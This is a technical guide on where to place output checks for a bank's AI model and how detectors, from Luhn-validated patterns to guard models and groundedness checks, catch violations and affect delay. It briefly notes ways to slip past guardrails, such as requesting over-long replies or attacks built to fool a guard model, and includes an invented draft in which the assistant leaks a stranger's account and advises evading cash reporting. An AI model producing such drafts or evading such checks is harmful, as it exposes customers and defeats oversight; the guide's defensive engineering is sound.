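A separate control service handles the tasks that require looking things up. When a request arrives, it authenticates the caller, identifies the model, checks whether this person or application may use it, checks the budget and obtains the vendor's credential. A small program inside Envoy handles the tasks that only involve computation on the text. It translates the request into the vendor's format, translates the reply back piece by piece and counts the tokens. This work is done inside Envoy because a streamed reply can arrive in thousands of pieces, and the delay from calling an outside service for each one would add up. A third component produces statistics from a copy of the traffic, so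 it doesn't delay requests or replies.

In September 2026, more than 12,000 developers used PayPal's gateway. It served hundreds of business use cases, including a voice service with over 2,000 simultaneous calls, and handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. By PayPal's own measure, it was available 99.999% of the time, equivalent to about five minutes of downtime a year.

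PayPal introduced the new system without asking any team to change its application. Engineers first put Envoy in front of the existing gateway, where it changed nothing, and then moved one function at a time into the new system. The new system has about 52,000 lines of code and another 35,000 lines of tests.

#### What 4 milliseconds covers

In a benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The researchers sent up to about 2,260 requests a second to a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds to respond. Doubling the load barely changed the delay, and no request failed. They did not test higher loads.

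The figure excludes all work on the reply's text, even the translation, because the clock stopped when the reply began to arrive. The simulated users ran in the same cluster as the gateway and shared one credential, so the gateway could authenticate them from memory. The measured work consisted of authentication, finding the model, supplying the credential and rewriting the request. Scanning the prompt for sensitive data or running a guard model would add to the time. Uber's median for one guard-model verdict, 95 milliseconds, is about 24 times as long. The benchmark is good evidence that routing traffic through a gateway need not be slow, but it gives little indication of how long judging answers there would take.

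#### What the gateway governs

PayPal's gateway mainly controls who may use which model, how much they may spend, and whether sensitive data leaves in a prompt. By default it does not hold replies for inspection. It processes replies when it has to restore values it replaced with surrogates, but it doesn't search them for violations. The researchers list more safety and quality controls as work in progress.

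If the bank installed the same system with the same defaults, it could keep customers' card numbers from outside vendors, but the draft with the wrong account number would still reach the customer.

PayPal's gateway does not scan every prompt that passes through it. PayPal turns the scan on for individual uses whose data requires it, through configuration and a flag in the request. This is reasonable because uses differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. But routing all traffic through a gateway does not mean that the gateway checks all of it, so an auditor should ask for evidence of both.

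### Central enforcement or checks owned by each application

The main argument for central enforcement is that it does not rely on every team connecting its checks correctly. Suppose each of 20 teams has a 95% chance of doing this and keeping the checks connected. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A gateway that applications cannot bypass replaces those 20 possible points of failure with one component that specialists can test thoroughly.

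A shared gateway also separates the people who want to release a feature from the people who can switch off a check. A product team with a deadline has a strong incentive to loosen a detector that keeps blocking its demonstration. If someone else controls the detector, the team has to explain why the rule is wrong. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the same shift as moving the security burden from individual users to central administrators.

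The first argument for local ownership is that the team that owns an application knows it better than a central team does. The complaints team knows that a "goodwill payment" is a refund under another name, and that staff read every letter before it goes out. The central team doesn't know this, so it would probably write a rule that misses goodwill payments and blocks more letters than it needs to. The application's team also hears its users complain, and it can correct a bad rule that afternoon instead of waiting behind 19 other teams.

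Local checks also limit the damage from a mistake. If a new rule wrongly blocked 5% of harmless replies, it would stop about 2,500 a day in an application that sends 50,000. If the central team applied the same rule everywhere, it would stop about 50,000 harmless replies a day, in applications whose owners had changed nothing. A gateway failure also affects every application at once, and a gateway that holds the credentials for every vendor is an attractive target for attackers.

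Separating the knowledge behind a rule from the software that applies it resolves much of this disagreement. Uber does this with its shared guard model and separate lists for each agent. The complaints team can write its own entry about goodwill payments without running a detector.

A shared service can judge whether text is abusive from the text alone. To check account numbers, it also needs the customer's identity. The bank would still rely on each team to send the right identity, and a team that sends the wrong one will get a wrong verdict even if the detector works correctly. Central enforcement is therefore strongest for rules that need only the text, and it loses much of its advantage when a rule also needs the application's data.

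### Local checkpoints with central policy and records

For this reason, many designs keep a small checkpoint near each application and centralise the rules, the compute-intensive detectors and the records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version for AI agents. A sidecar removes personal data and limits what each agent may do, then forwards the agent's calls to a central gateway. The gateway applies policies that span several agents, such as budgets, and links the agents' records. This design keeps local checks fast and lets one team follow what happens across the whole organisation.

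Singapore has moved towards a mixture from the opposite direction. It started with a service that agencies had to call themselves, then added a shared path. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that PlatformAI offers agencies approved commercial models with Sentinel built in, so agencies using those models don't have to write the call. But the article describes Sentinel as focused on protecting prompts, so an agency worried about replies should confirm which filters run on them.

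At the bank, the mixture could work as follows. The customer assistant sends its request through a gateway, which supplies the vendor's key and removes card numbers from the prompt. The assistant's code turns the returned draft into a finished reply. A small library then holds the reply and compares any account numbers in it with the customer's accounts. If they match, the library sends the reply and the customer's question to the shared checking service, where a guard model applies INV-3. The library then carries out the verdict. Policies come from the control plane, and both the library and the service send their events to the same record.

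The library should do as little as possible. If it only holds text, checks it against a few patterns, requests verdicts and carries them out, its code will rarely change and the bank will seldom need 20 new releases. Policies and guard models change more often, but the central team can update those without changing the applications. The bank can also build the library into the template that developers use to start a new application, so that they would have to remove it deliberately.

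Two layers also make missing checks easier to notice. The gateway counts the drafts each application receives, and the checking service counts the replies each application submits. Suppose the complaints tool normally receives 10,000 drafts a day and submits 10,000 replies. If a new release raises the drafts to 20,000 while the replies stay at 10,000, the release probably added an unchecked model call, as in the example of the unchecked summary. The counts can differ for legitimate reasons, because an application may call a model several times to produce one reply, but an unexplained change in their ratio is worth investigating. The comparison works only if both counts are complete. PayPal writes its usage records in the proxy itself, after an earlier arrangement lost some without warning.

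With this mixture, the bank has to maintain a gateway, a library and a checking service, and a single reply may pass through all three. When a customer complains about a blocked answer, someone has to work out which layer blocked it. An organisation with two or three applications and one development team would probably do better with a library alone, as long as it keeps its rules outside the code so that it can move them later.

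### Choosing a placement

Each row of the table starts from a rule or a situation. An application with several kinds of rule may need several rows.

| Situation | Where to put the check | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| The rule depends on data that only the application holds, such as the customer's accounts or the current rate sheet | A library in the application, applied to the finished reply | Every route to the customer passes through it, including summaries and automatic emails |
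| The rule needs a large guard model | A shared checking service, called by a checkpoint in or beside the application | The request includes the customer's question, and the delay is acceptable from where the application runs |
| Sensitive data must not reach an outside model vendor | A gateway | Applications hold no vendor keys, and the scan is switched on for each use that needs it |
| Many teams share one platform, and the rules are simple patterns | A sidecar that the platform adds automatically | No application runs outside the platform |
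| The bank bought the application and cannot change its code | A proxy between the application and its users | The proxy can read the traffic and find out who the user is |
| The text is not live traffic, such as training data or a batch of old letters | A shared checking service | The job stops if the service is unavailable |
| One team runs one or two applications | A library | The rules are stored outside the code |
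| Someone must show that every reply was checked | A gateway to count the model's drafts, and a checking service to record verdicts | Somebody compares the two counts for each application |

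## How detectors recognise a violation in a single output

The simplest detectors search for a sequence of characters, and the most elaborate ones compare the text with a written policy, rule by rule. The elaborate ones usually take longer, and the simple ones are still needed because the two kinds make different mistakes. These detectors check one output at a time, so they miss violations that become apparent only across several conversations.

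### Patterns with validation

A pattern describes the format of a piece of text, such as 16 digits with or without spaces between them. Developers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation that most programming languages support. The software searches the reply and returns each match with its position so that the checkpoint can redact the matched text.

Shape alone causes many false alarms, since order numbers and transaction references can also have 16 digits. A validation step removes most of them. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the Luhn formula derives from the other digits. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which Visa Acceptance's *Testing guide* lists for trying out payment software, shows how the check works:

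1. Leave the last digit as it is, double the one before it, and keep doubling every second digit towards the left. Here the 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none in this number.
3. Add everything up. The 4 contributes 8, the seven doubled 1s contribute 14 and the eight unchanged 1s contribute 8, for a total of 30.
4. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10, and 30 is.

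If a typing error turned the last digit into a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. The formula catches every single-digit error, but about 1 random number in 10 still passes, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits is valid for any first 15 digits. If the bank's replies contained 3,000 sixteen-digit transaction references a day, the check would remove about 2,700 and leave about 300 that look like card numbers. The detector can remove more by requiring opening digits that a card issuer uses, or a word such as "card" nearby. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits, and only about 1 random candidate in 97 passes.

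Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, combines several of these steps. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, it runs its detectors, adjusts their scores using nearby context words, removes duplicates, drops low-scoring results, and finally removes any terms on a permitted list. The default minimum score is 0, so Presidio keeps even the weakest matches unless an administrator raises it. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, explains that a pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum. These scores are fixed weights, not probabilities, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such matches are real.

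Some detectors deliberately ignore test numbers. The detector described in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, for example, requires a number to pass the Luhn check but does not flag numbers that financial institutions reserve for testing. Someone who tests it with 4111 1111 1111 1111 may get no alert and wrongly conclude that the detector is broken.

Patterns also miss text written in an unexpected form. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio and two other systems on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, with typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations and mixed languages. Presidio found every US social security number in both sets because the format is rigid. But it missed email addresses written like "john at gmail dot com", and its recall for card numbers fell from 90% on the tidy texts to 70% on the messy ones, mostly because of odd spacing and missing separators. It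 also wrongly labelled plain numbers such as 6574 as dates.

Language models usually write more neatly than customers do, so patterns probably work better on outputs than on inputs. However, a user can ask the assistant to write an account number in words, which no digit pattern will match.

Patterns work well for anything with a fixed form, such as card numbers, account numbers, email addresses and internal project code names. For account numbers, the bank also needs the customer lookup described earlier.

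### Entity recognition for names and addresses

Names have no fixed format or check digit, so developers find them with entity recognition, which relies on a model trained on text where people have marked the names, places and organisations. For each word in the reply, the model uses the word and its neighbours to calculate how well each label fits, such as the start of a person's name, the continuation of one, a place, or none of these. The software then joins neighbouring words that belong to the same entity and returns each entity's type and position. Because this method uses context, it can find names that are not on any list.

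Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, measured what entity recognition adds to pattern matching. They generated 100 CVs, each with nine pieces of personal data, including a referee's name. Pattern matching plus a search for the applicant's own name caught 800 of the 900 items, missing all 100 referees' names. Three designs that added entity recognition caught all 900. The fastest took about 67 times as long as patterns alone, but still less than a five-hundredth of the language model's own processing time.

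The perfect score is less impressive because the CVs all had the same layout and drew on only ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The researchers also had to correct two recurring errors in the entity model. It sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below, and it labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, as a person. They fixed the second error with a list of words that never count as names, and they note that each project needs its own list. A bank, for example, would have to include a savings account called Victoria Saver.

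Messy text shows the weak points more clearly. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, the entity model from spaCy, an open-source language library that Presidio also uses, still found 95% of people's names in such text, but its recall for places fell to 45.7%, from 72.5% on tidy text. The researchers had used software to invent many of the town names, such as Salaston and Kellieborough, so a model may do better with real ones. The model often labelled places as people when their names resembled people's names, as with East David. Where punctuation was missing, it also ran entities together, labelling a name, the abbreviation "dob" and a date of birth as one long name.

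The third system in that test was a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers asked to list the personal data in each text. It handled typos much better. But it found only 78% of the names in the messy set, often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, and returned output that the software couldn't process in 2.5% of cases. Some of its errors would not matter to a bank. For example, the researchers counted a town as missed when the model included it in a longer address, although redacting the address would also have removed the town.

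Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running the three systems together and merging the results, because the systems failed on different inputs. This should raise recall, but it also combines the false alarms from all three unless the merging step removes some.

Most names in the bank assistant's replies are harmless, because it greets customers by name and mentions people they have paid. Finding a name is therefore not enough to identify a violation. The checkpoint can reduce false alarms by sending along the names that belong in the conversation. The bank would then search for the customer's name in order to leave it in, whereas Yashwant and colleagues use a similar method to remove names. Their software already has the name of the person whose CV it is processing, so it searches for that name and deletes it.

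### Small classifiers and embedding similarity

An insult has no fixed format and need not contain a name. A text classifier learns to recognise such content from labelled examples. Many small classifiers take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that another model calculates from the text, rather than the words themselves. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a classifier can recognise an insult that never appeared in its training examples.

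LionGuard 2, GovTech's moderation model, first sends each text to an OpenAI model that returns 3,072 numbers (Tan, Chua and colleagues, *LionGuard 2*, 2025). A small network turns those numbers into scores for six categories of harm, plus one overall score for safe or unsafe. Some categories have two levels, such as discriminatory remarks and outright hate speech, and the design prevents the severe level from scoring higher than the mild one. The network takes up 3.2 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

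The developers trained only this small network and left the embedding model unchanged. In an early trial, fine-tuning a large guard model took almost a thousand times as long, on far more expensive hardware. The large model did slightly worse on one of their tests and four percentage points better on another.

#### Local language

People in Singapore mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in one sentence and with local slang. On a test of this mixed language, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88%, compared with 64% for OpenAI's moderation service. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

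Most of the advantage came from the training data. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on Singaporean forum comments alone, it averaged an F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% when they used only public English datasets. Adding the public datasets to the local comments raised the average only to 81.5%. The developers labelled the comments with three language models, chosen for their agreement with six human reviewers. This makes the method practical for an organisation with plenty of its own text but few people to label it.

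Translating comments into Malay and Tamil with a language model made the classifier worse, possibly because the translations lost some of the abuse. In *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, Thian reports F1 scores of 88% for Chinese, 78% for Malay and 67% for Tamil on the same test. Some competitors scored higher on Tamil.

An assistant usually answers in the language of the question, so the bank's output detectors must handle whatever mix of languages its customers use. The bank should therefore test a classifier on its own assistant's replies before trusting the vendor's figures.

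#### The embedding model is part of the detector

LionGuard 2 spends almost all its processing time calculating the embedding, which takes about 60 times as long per word as running the classifier. This step also sends the text to OpenAI, so a bank that checked replies for abuse this way would send customers' details to another company. GovTech Singapore's demonstration page, *LionGuard*, offers alternatives. Version 2.1 uses a Google service, and version 2-lite uses a small embedding model that an organisation can run on its own machines. Each classifier only works with embeddings from the model it was trained with, so developers have to retrain it if a vendor withdraws or changes that model.

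The policy also has to specify which score determines a violation. In about 4% of examples, LionGuard 2's overall score and its category scores gave conflicting results on whether the text was safe. The developers kept both because the overall score improved accuracy.

#### Comparing a reply with a reference text

Embeddings are also useful without a trained classifier. The service can measure how close a reply's embedding is to the embedding of a reference text. For example, if each embedding had only three numbers, a sentence in the system prompt might be at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a reply at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A second reply at (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. These embeddings all have a geometric length of 1, so the score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly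 the same direction. The first reply is much closer to the system prompt than the second.

GovTech suggests detecting a leaked system prompt by counting the words the reply shares with it, or by using embeddings to compare their meanings. Counting words takes little compute and works when the assistant copies its instructions. If the prompt contains "do not discuss the spring branch closures" and the assistant replies "I've been told to keep quiet about which offices are shutting in April", hardly any words match, but the embeddings may still be close.

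Similarity works less well for rules about advice. "You should sell your shares" and "I can't tell you whether to sell your shares" probably have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject, but only the first breaks INV-3, the bank's rule on investment advice. Off-topic detectors can also make mistakes. According to GovTech, classifiers that judge relevance from the system prompt with few or no examples reject many valid queries, so GovTech trained its own off-topic model.

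### Guard models with built-in categories

A guard model can use more context than a small classifier because it is a full language model. The service puts the customer's question, the draft reply and usually a list of harm categories into one prompt. The prompt includes the question because some replies are violations only in response to certain questions. The model then generates a short answer, such as "unsafe" and the name of a category.

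A one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, an open-source guardrail platform, describe how to get a score from it. Before a language model generates a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a number for every token it could choose, and a higher number makes that token more likely. OpenGuardrails takes these numbers for only two candidates for the first token, "safe" and "unsafe", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

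score = e^(unsafe) / (e^(safe) + e^(unsafe))

Suppose the model calculates 0.8 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe". Since e^0.8 is about 2.23 and e^1.2 is about 3.32, the score is 3.32 / (2.23 + 3.32), or 0.60. The service flags the reply if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. If the model had calculated the same number for "safe" and "unsafe", the score would be 0.5.

The method takes very little compute because the model has to generate only one token. Administrators can also adjust each application separately, because every request to OpenGuardrails can include its own threshold and list of active categories. The bank could therefore run the complaints tool and the customer assistant on the same model with different settings.

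The names of the settings can be misleading, however. Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of a violation, which requires a low threshold, but their example settings are 0.3 for "low", 0.5 for "medium" and 0.7 for "high". An administrator who chose "high" for stricter checks could get the most lenient ones. Testing a few borderline replies at each setting would show which is strictest.

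A score of 0.60 reflects how much probability the model gives one word relative to another. It doesn't mean that 60% of replies with that score are violations. Finding the actual share requires comparing the scores with labelled replies.

Some guard models don't return a score. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard returns text labels, including one for controversial content, and an administrator can choose only whether to treat such content as safe or unsafe. Wang and Li, who are promoting a competing product, consider this too coarse for companies. Their objection is reasonable for an organisation that wants different settings for different applications.

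Built-in categories suit harms that most organisations define in roughly the same way, such as hate, violence and help with crime. They don't cover the bank's own rules on refunds or investments. Guard models don't replace the detectors for personal data either. OpenGuardrails, for example, uses a separate entity recognition pipeline for that. Wang and Li acknowledge that attacks designed for their model could still fool it, and that it needs different training for different regions.

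### Language models that apply a written policy

Other guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, receive the written rules along with the reply. They must work out which rules apply and whether the reply breaks them, which is harder than recognising a familiar kind of harm. They often do better if they write out their reasoning first, but this can take several times as long.

#### AdaGuard

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the US bank Capital One that can choose when to reason at length. It takes a text and a list of policies and returns a separate verdict for each policy. Developers can turn reasoning off, turn it on for every policy, or let the model choose. When the model chooses, it starts by labelling each policy as easy or hard to judge for this text. It gives verdicts on easy policies immediately, but for each hard one it first writes down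 what the policy covers and compares the text with it.

Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "Our bond fund has done well, and many people your age hold it." The sentence clearly doesn't break a ban on abusive language, but it is hard to tell whether it breaks INV-3, because it could be a statement of fact or a recommendation. AdaGuard should therefore focus only on INV-3.

The researchers had to train this behaviour in two stages. The model first learned from worked examples, but afterwards it almost never chose to reason. In the second stage, it learned by trial and error. Whenever it reasoned about a policy, the researchers had it judge the same policy again without reasoning and compared the verdicts. The model received its largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and its largest penalty when reasoning made a correct one wrong. The model trained this way reasoned about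 32% of policies, whereas without the comparison it came to reason about nearly every policy.

On policies that were new to the model, reasoning selectively gave an F1 of 88.2%, the same as reasoning every time, but took about two thirds as long. Without reasoning, the model still scored 86.6% in less than a quarter of the time. The overall gain from reasoning is small because most policies were easy to judge. Reasoning helped much more on the hard ones, but the model still scored only about 64% on them, compared with 90% on the easy ones.

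Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict for about 23% of the policies that the model reasoned about, but turned a correct verdict into a wrong one for about 17%. The same study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which has three levels of reasoning. On the new policies, the highest level took almost eight times as long as the lowest and scored 77.7%, compared with 86.7% for the lowest. A verdict can therefore be wrong even if it comes with a long explanation that convinces a reviewer.

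Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested AdaGuard on users' inputs, not models' replies. The test policies also came from the same automatic process as the training policies, although they covered different subjects. Capital One's results are a good reason to try the approach at a bank, but they don't show how well it would apply INV-3 to the assistant's drafts.

#### Latent policy guardrails

Li and colleagues, whose deletion test showed that guard models sometimes ignore the rules they receive, shorten the reasoning differently. A language model normally reasons by generating one word at a time and adding each word to its next input. Their latent policy guardrail reasons without generating words. At each step, it slightly adjusts the list of numbers that the model has calculated internally and feeds the result back in as the next input.

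The model uses some of its unwritten reasoning steps to work out the user's intention and others to find the relevant rules. It then writes only a verdict and the number of the rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". With ten steps in total, it is nearly as accurate as when it reasons in words.

To teach the guardrail what these hidden steps should contain, the researchers first had another model write out its reasoning in full. The guardrail learned to preserve the gist of each stage and to match the other model's internal state when that model began its verdict. Without this matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The guardrail ran about 11 times as fast as a model of similar size that reasons in words.

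The disadvantage is that nobody can read the hidden steps. If the complaints team disputes a block, a reviewer can look up policy 3 but has no explanation of why it applied. That may be enough for a clear-cut rule, but two careful people disagreed about 18 replies in 100 under INV-3, so the bank would probably want a written explanation there, at least for the drafts it blocks.

### Groundedness checks

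A reply can be polite, on topic and free of personal data but still quote the wrong savings rate. A groundedness check compares the reply with the documents that the application gave the model, such as the bank's rate sheet. The basic method has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims that can each be right or wrong separately. "The Saver account pays 4.5%, and you can withdraw money at any time" contains two. A language model usually does the splitting, and it should replace words like "it" with what they refer to.
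2. For each claim, find the most relevant passages in the documents, often using embedding similarity.
3. Compare the claim with those passages. A language model, or a smaller model trained for this task, decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.
4. Combine the results into a verdict or score.

If the rate sheet shows 3.9% and allows withdrawals at any time, it contradicts the first claim and supports the second. Half the claims have support, so a simple score would be 0.5.

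A simple average can hide a serious error, though. If the same reply also contained nine correct claims about opening hours and paperwork, the wrong rate would lower the score only to 0.9, which is above most thresholds. For a bank, it makes more sense to treat any contradicted figure as a violation, however many other claims are correct.

Splitting an output into claims can also cause errors. The sentence "New customers get 3.9% for the first year" becomes misleading if the rate and the condition end up in separate claims. Some sentences, such as "I'm sorry about the delay", make no factual claim, and a badly designed check will count them as unsupported.

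The most important limitation of a groundedness check is that it measures agreement with the documents, not truth. If the rate sheet is out of date, a reply with last year's rate passes. The check also doesn't catch errors in the lookup itself. The draft with the stranger's account number would pass because the record the assistant looked up contains that number.

Each claim needs its own search and comparison, so longer replies take longer to check. A detector can often avoid some of this work. GovTech's overview also mentions checking citations and validating facts against structured data. If the bank keeps its rates in a database, a pattern can find every percentage near the name of a savings account, and a lookup can compare each one with the current rate. This is faster than using a language model and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Only claims without a database entry, such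 as who can open an account, then need the full check.

### One reply through all six

A real reply rarely has more than one or two faults. The invented one below has several, to show how the detectors differ. A customer has asked why her transfer failed, how to pay in £30,000 in cash without the bank asking about it, and what to do with her shares. The assistant drafts this answer:

1. "Your transfer went to account 4417 0926, which belongs to Daniel Reyes of 14 Mill Lane."
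2. "Only a fool sends money without checking the number."
3. "To avoid questions about the cash, pay it in over several days."
4. "Our Saver account pays 4.5%."
5. "At your age, you'd do better to sell your shares and put the money there."

The results in the table follow from how each detector works and are not measurements. A badly chosen threshold or an unusual phrase could change any of them.

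| Detector | What it should flag | What it misses, and why | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with account lookup | The account number in sentence 1 | The name beside it, which has no fixed format | Shortest |
| Entity recognition | "Daniel Reyes" and, less reliably, "14 Mill Lane" | Sentences 2 to 5, which name nobody | Short |
| Small classifier for abuse | The insult in sentence 2 | Sentence 3, because its wording is polite | Short, apart from the embedding |
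| Guard model with built-in categories | Sentence 3 as help with a crime, and probably the insult | Sentence 5, unless financial advice is one of its categories | Medium |
| Language model with INV-3 | The recommendation in sentence 5 | Everything else, because INV-3 doesn't cover it | Long, if it reasons in words |
| Groundedness check | The rate in sentence 4, which should be 3.9% | Sentence 1, because it matches the record that the assistant looked up | Long, and longer with every claim |

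The account number alone is enough to block the draft, so a service that stops at the first violation would never record the other violations. The bank's engineers would repair the customer lookup and might consider the problem solved. The next day, the assistant could quote the right account number and still tell the customer to sell her shares. The service can catch such violations by running the remaining detectors on blocked drafts afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the answer.

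The overlap in sentence 2 is also useful. If the small classifier and the guard model regularly disagree about insults, the replies they disagree on are good ones for a person to read.

### Which detector for which violation

For most classes of violation, it makes sense to start with the detector that needs the least compute to find the typical case, then add one that covers what it misses. Advice and commitments are the exception, because a low-compute detector has no reliable patterns to search for until the bank has collected enough labelled examples of its own.

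| Class of violation | Start with | Then add | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Patterns with validation, and a lookup of the customer's accounts | Entity recognition for names and addresses | Misses numbers written in words. Flags names that belong in the conversation. |
| Harmful content | A small classifier tested on the customers' own language | A guard model that also receives the question | Misses polite wording and unfamiliar slang |
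| Off-topic answers | A small classifier, or similarity to a list of the application's tasks | A language model that applies the application's allowlist | Rejects unusual but legitimate requests |
| Claims unsupported by the source documents | A pattern and a database lookup for rates and fees | A groundedness check for the other claims | Passes claims from a wrong or outdated document |
| Unauthorised advice or commitments | A language model that applies the written rule | A small classifier trained on the bank's own labelled replies | Confuses facts with recommendations, and misapplies exceptions |
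| Disclosed internal instructions | Word overlap with the system prompt | Embedding similarity, for paraphrases | Flags replies that explain a public rule which the prompt also contains |

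## Checking in real time: delay, streamed answers and failures

An inline check makes the customer wait, and it can break. A check that runs on a copy after delivery causes neither problem, but it can't stop a bad answer from reaching the customer. The bank therefore has to decide which rules justify a wait.

### Which checks have to finish before delivery

A check has to run inline if delivering the output does the harm. Once a customer has read a stranger's account number, the bank can only apologise and report the breach. Investment advice is similar, because a customer may act on it within minutes. Any rule that blocks, redacts or replaces output also needs an inline check. Pal and colleagues explain that Uber's guardrail can't run in the background because its verdict determines whether a message goes through.

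Other checks can wait until the answer has been sent. Little changes if the bank finds out an hour later that the assistant wrote somebody's school essay. A slow groundedness check on claims about opening hours can run overnight, and the bank can write to anyone who got a wrong answer. New detectors should also run after the answer is sent until somebody has measured their false alarms.

How long a check can take depends on the application. A member of staff reads every letter from the complaints tool before it goes out, so a ten-second check delays nobody. But users of the customer assistant would notice a ten-second delay on every answer.

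The bank can send the customer's question to the detectors and the model at the same time, then discard the model's draft if the detectors flag the question. The check adds no delay unless it takes longer than the draft. This is safe only if the assistant just writes text. If it can also move money, the check has to finish first. Uber uses this order, validating each request before its agents start work.

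### In parallel or in a chain

Several detectors can check a reply at the same time or one after another. If they run at the same time, the customer waits only for the slowest one, but every detector has to process every reply. Adding detectors also makes it more likely that at least one runs slowly. If each of six detectors is slow on 1% of replies, independently of the others, about 5.9% of replies will wait for a slow one (1 − 0.99^6).

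In a chain, a fast detector checks every reply and passes only the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate detector. If the bank's first check takes 20 milliseconds and flags 1.04% of replies, and the second takes 400 milliseconds, the mean delay is 20 + 0.0104 × 400, or about 24 milliseconds.

The 24-millisecond mean combines two very different delays. Each day, 989,600 replies are delayed by 20 milliseconds and 10,400 by 420. The 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of replies don't exceed, is 420 milliseconds because slightly more than 1% of replies go through both checks. If the first check flagged 0.9% instead, the mean would barely change, but the 99th percentile would drop to 20 milliseconds. The bank should therefore also track the share of replies that go through both checks.

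If flags fell at random, a customer who received ten replies would have about a 10% chance of at least one long wait. In practice, the same customers will probably wait repeatedly, because someone who asks about funds is likely to trigger the investment detector every time. The bank has only 500 violations a day, so at least 95% of the 10,400 flagged replies are harmless. The second check is meant to clear these false alarms, but it can't catch violations that the first check missed, because it never receives them.

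### Making a guard model fast

A guard model is often the slowest inline detector. Uber limits its guardrail to a small, fixed fraction of an application's total response time, or less than 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. Pal and colleagues meet this target mainly by taking advantage of repetition in the work.

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. Uber's model outputs a single token, allow or block, so nearly all the delay comes from processing the prompt.

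The instructions and policy text are the same every time and make up about 93% of that prompt's input tokens. The server stores the results of processing this shared text and reuses them, so it would need to process only about 70 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the results for the right text.

The reuse works only when the shared text comes first and is identical each time, because the model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. If the bank put the time or the customer's name at the top of the prompt, it would lose the benefit. The prompt should start with the general instructions, followed by the application's rules and then the reply.

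The choice of model also helps, because Uber's uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

#### Load and length

Pal and colleagues measured the delay on a single accelerator, a chip specialised for this kind of computation, under loads of 5 to 50 checks a second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds. The slowest calls were more sensitive to load, with the 99th percentile rising from 77 to 104 milliseconds and crossing 100 at 30 checks a second.

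These figures exclude delay added by the network and the application, and they are far below the 95-millisecond median from Uber's comparison of candidate models. The new serving design cut the delay by about 30%, which doesn't explain the whole difference, so the bank should measure its own system before promising a specific delay.

The bank's million responses a day average about 12 a second. If the busiest hour brings four times the average, one accelerator would have to handle about 46 checks a second, which is above the rate at which Uber's slowest calls missed the target. Two accelerators could share the load, and a third would provide cover if one failed.

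Uber also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they occupy an accelerator. These prompts make up 2.1% of its production traffic. If the same share of the bank's replies were too long to check, that would be 21,000 replies a day. Blocking them all would annoy a lot of customers, but letting them through would allow attackers to get around the guardrail easily by asking for long answers. The bank could instead split long replies into overlapping pieces and check each piece.

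A one-token verdict comes without an explanation, but the bank can run the blocked drafts again later with reasoning turned on.

### Routing by confidence

A chain can also pass on the texts that the first detector is unsure about, instead of the ones it flags. Chen (2026) tested this on users' prompts in *COGNIT-Guard*. A small classifier, based mainly on word frequencies, runs on an ordinary processor and estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. If the probability is at least 0.70 or at most 0.30, the classifier's answer stands. Otherwise, a larger model with 322 million parameters decides. The larger model may then catch some violations that the classifier would have narrowly let through.

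In a live test with 130 prompts, the classifier decided 123 on its own, in an average of 38.9 milliseconds. The other seven averaged 89.5 milliseconds, which brought the overall mean to 41.6. But the larger model's own processing takes only 21.8 milliseconds, so the first check is slower than the model it is meant to avoid using.

The routing still saved some time, because handing a prompt to the larger model added 28.8 milliseconds in this setup. Sending every prompt to the larger model would have taken about 50.6 milliseconds per prompt. With a faster connection to that model, the first check would probably have slowed the system down.

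A chain can be predicted to have a lower mean time than the second check alone only when t1 < (1 − p) × t2, where t1 and t2 are the times the first and second checks take and p is the share of texts that go on to the second. In Chen's test, the first check took 38.9 milliseconds, and the right-hand side is 47.9 milliseconds with the handover and 20.6 without it, so the chain lowers the mean only with the handover. For the bank's chain, the first check takes 20 milliseconds and the right-hand side is about 396, so the chain saves about 376 milliseconds per text on average.

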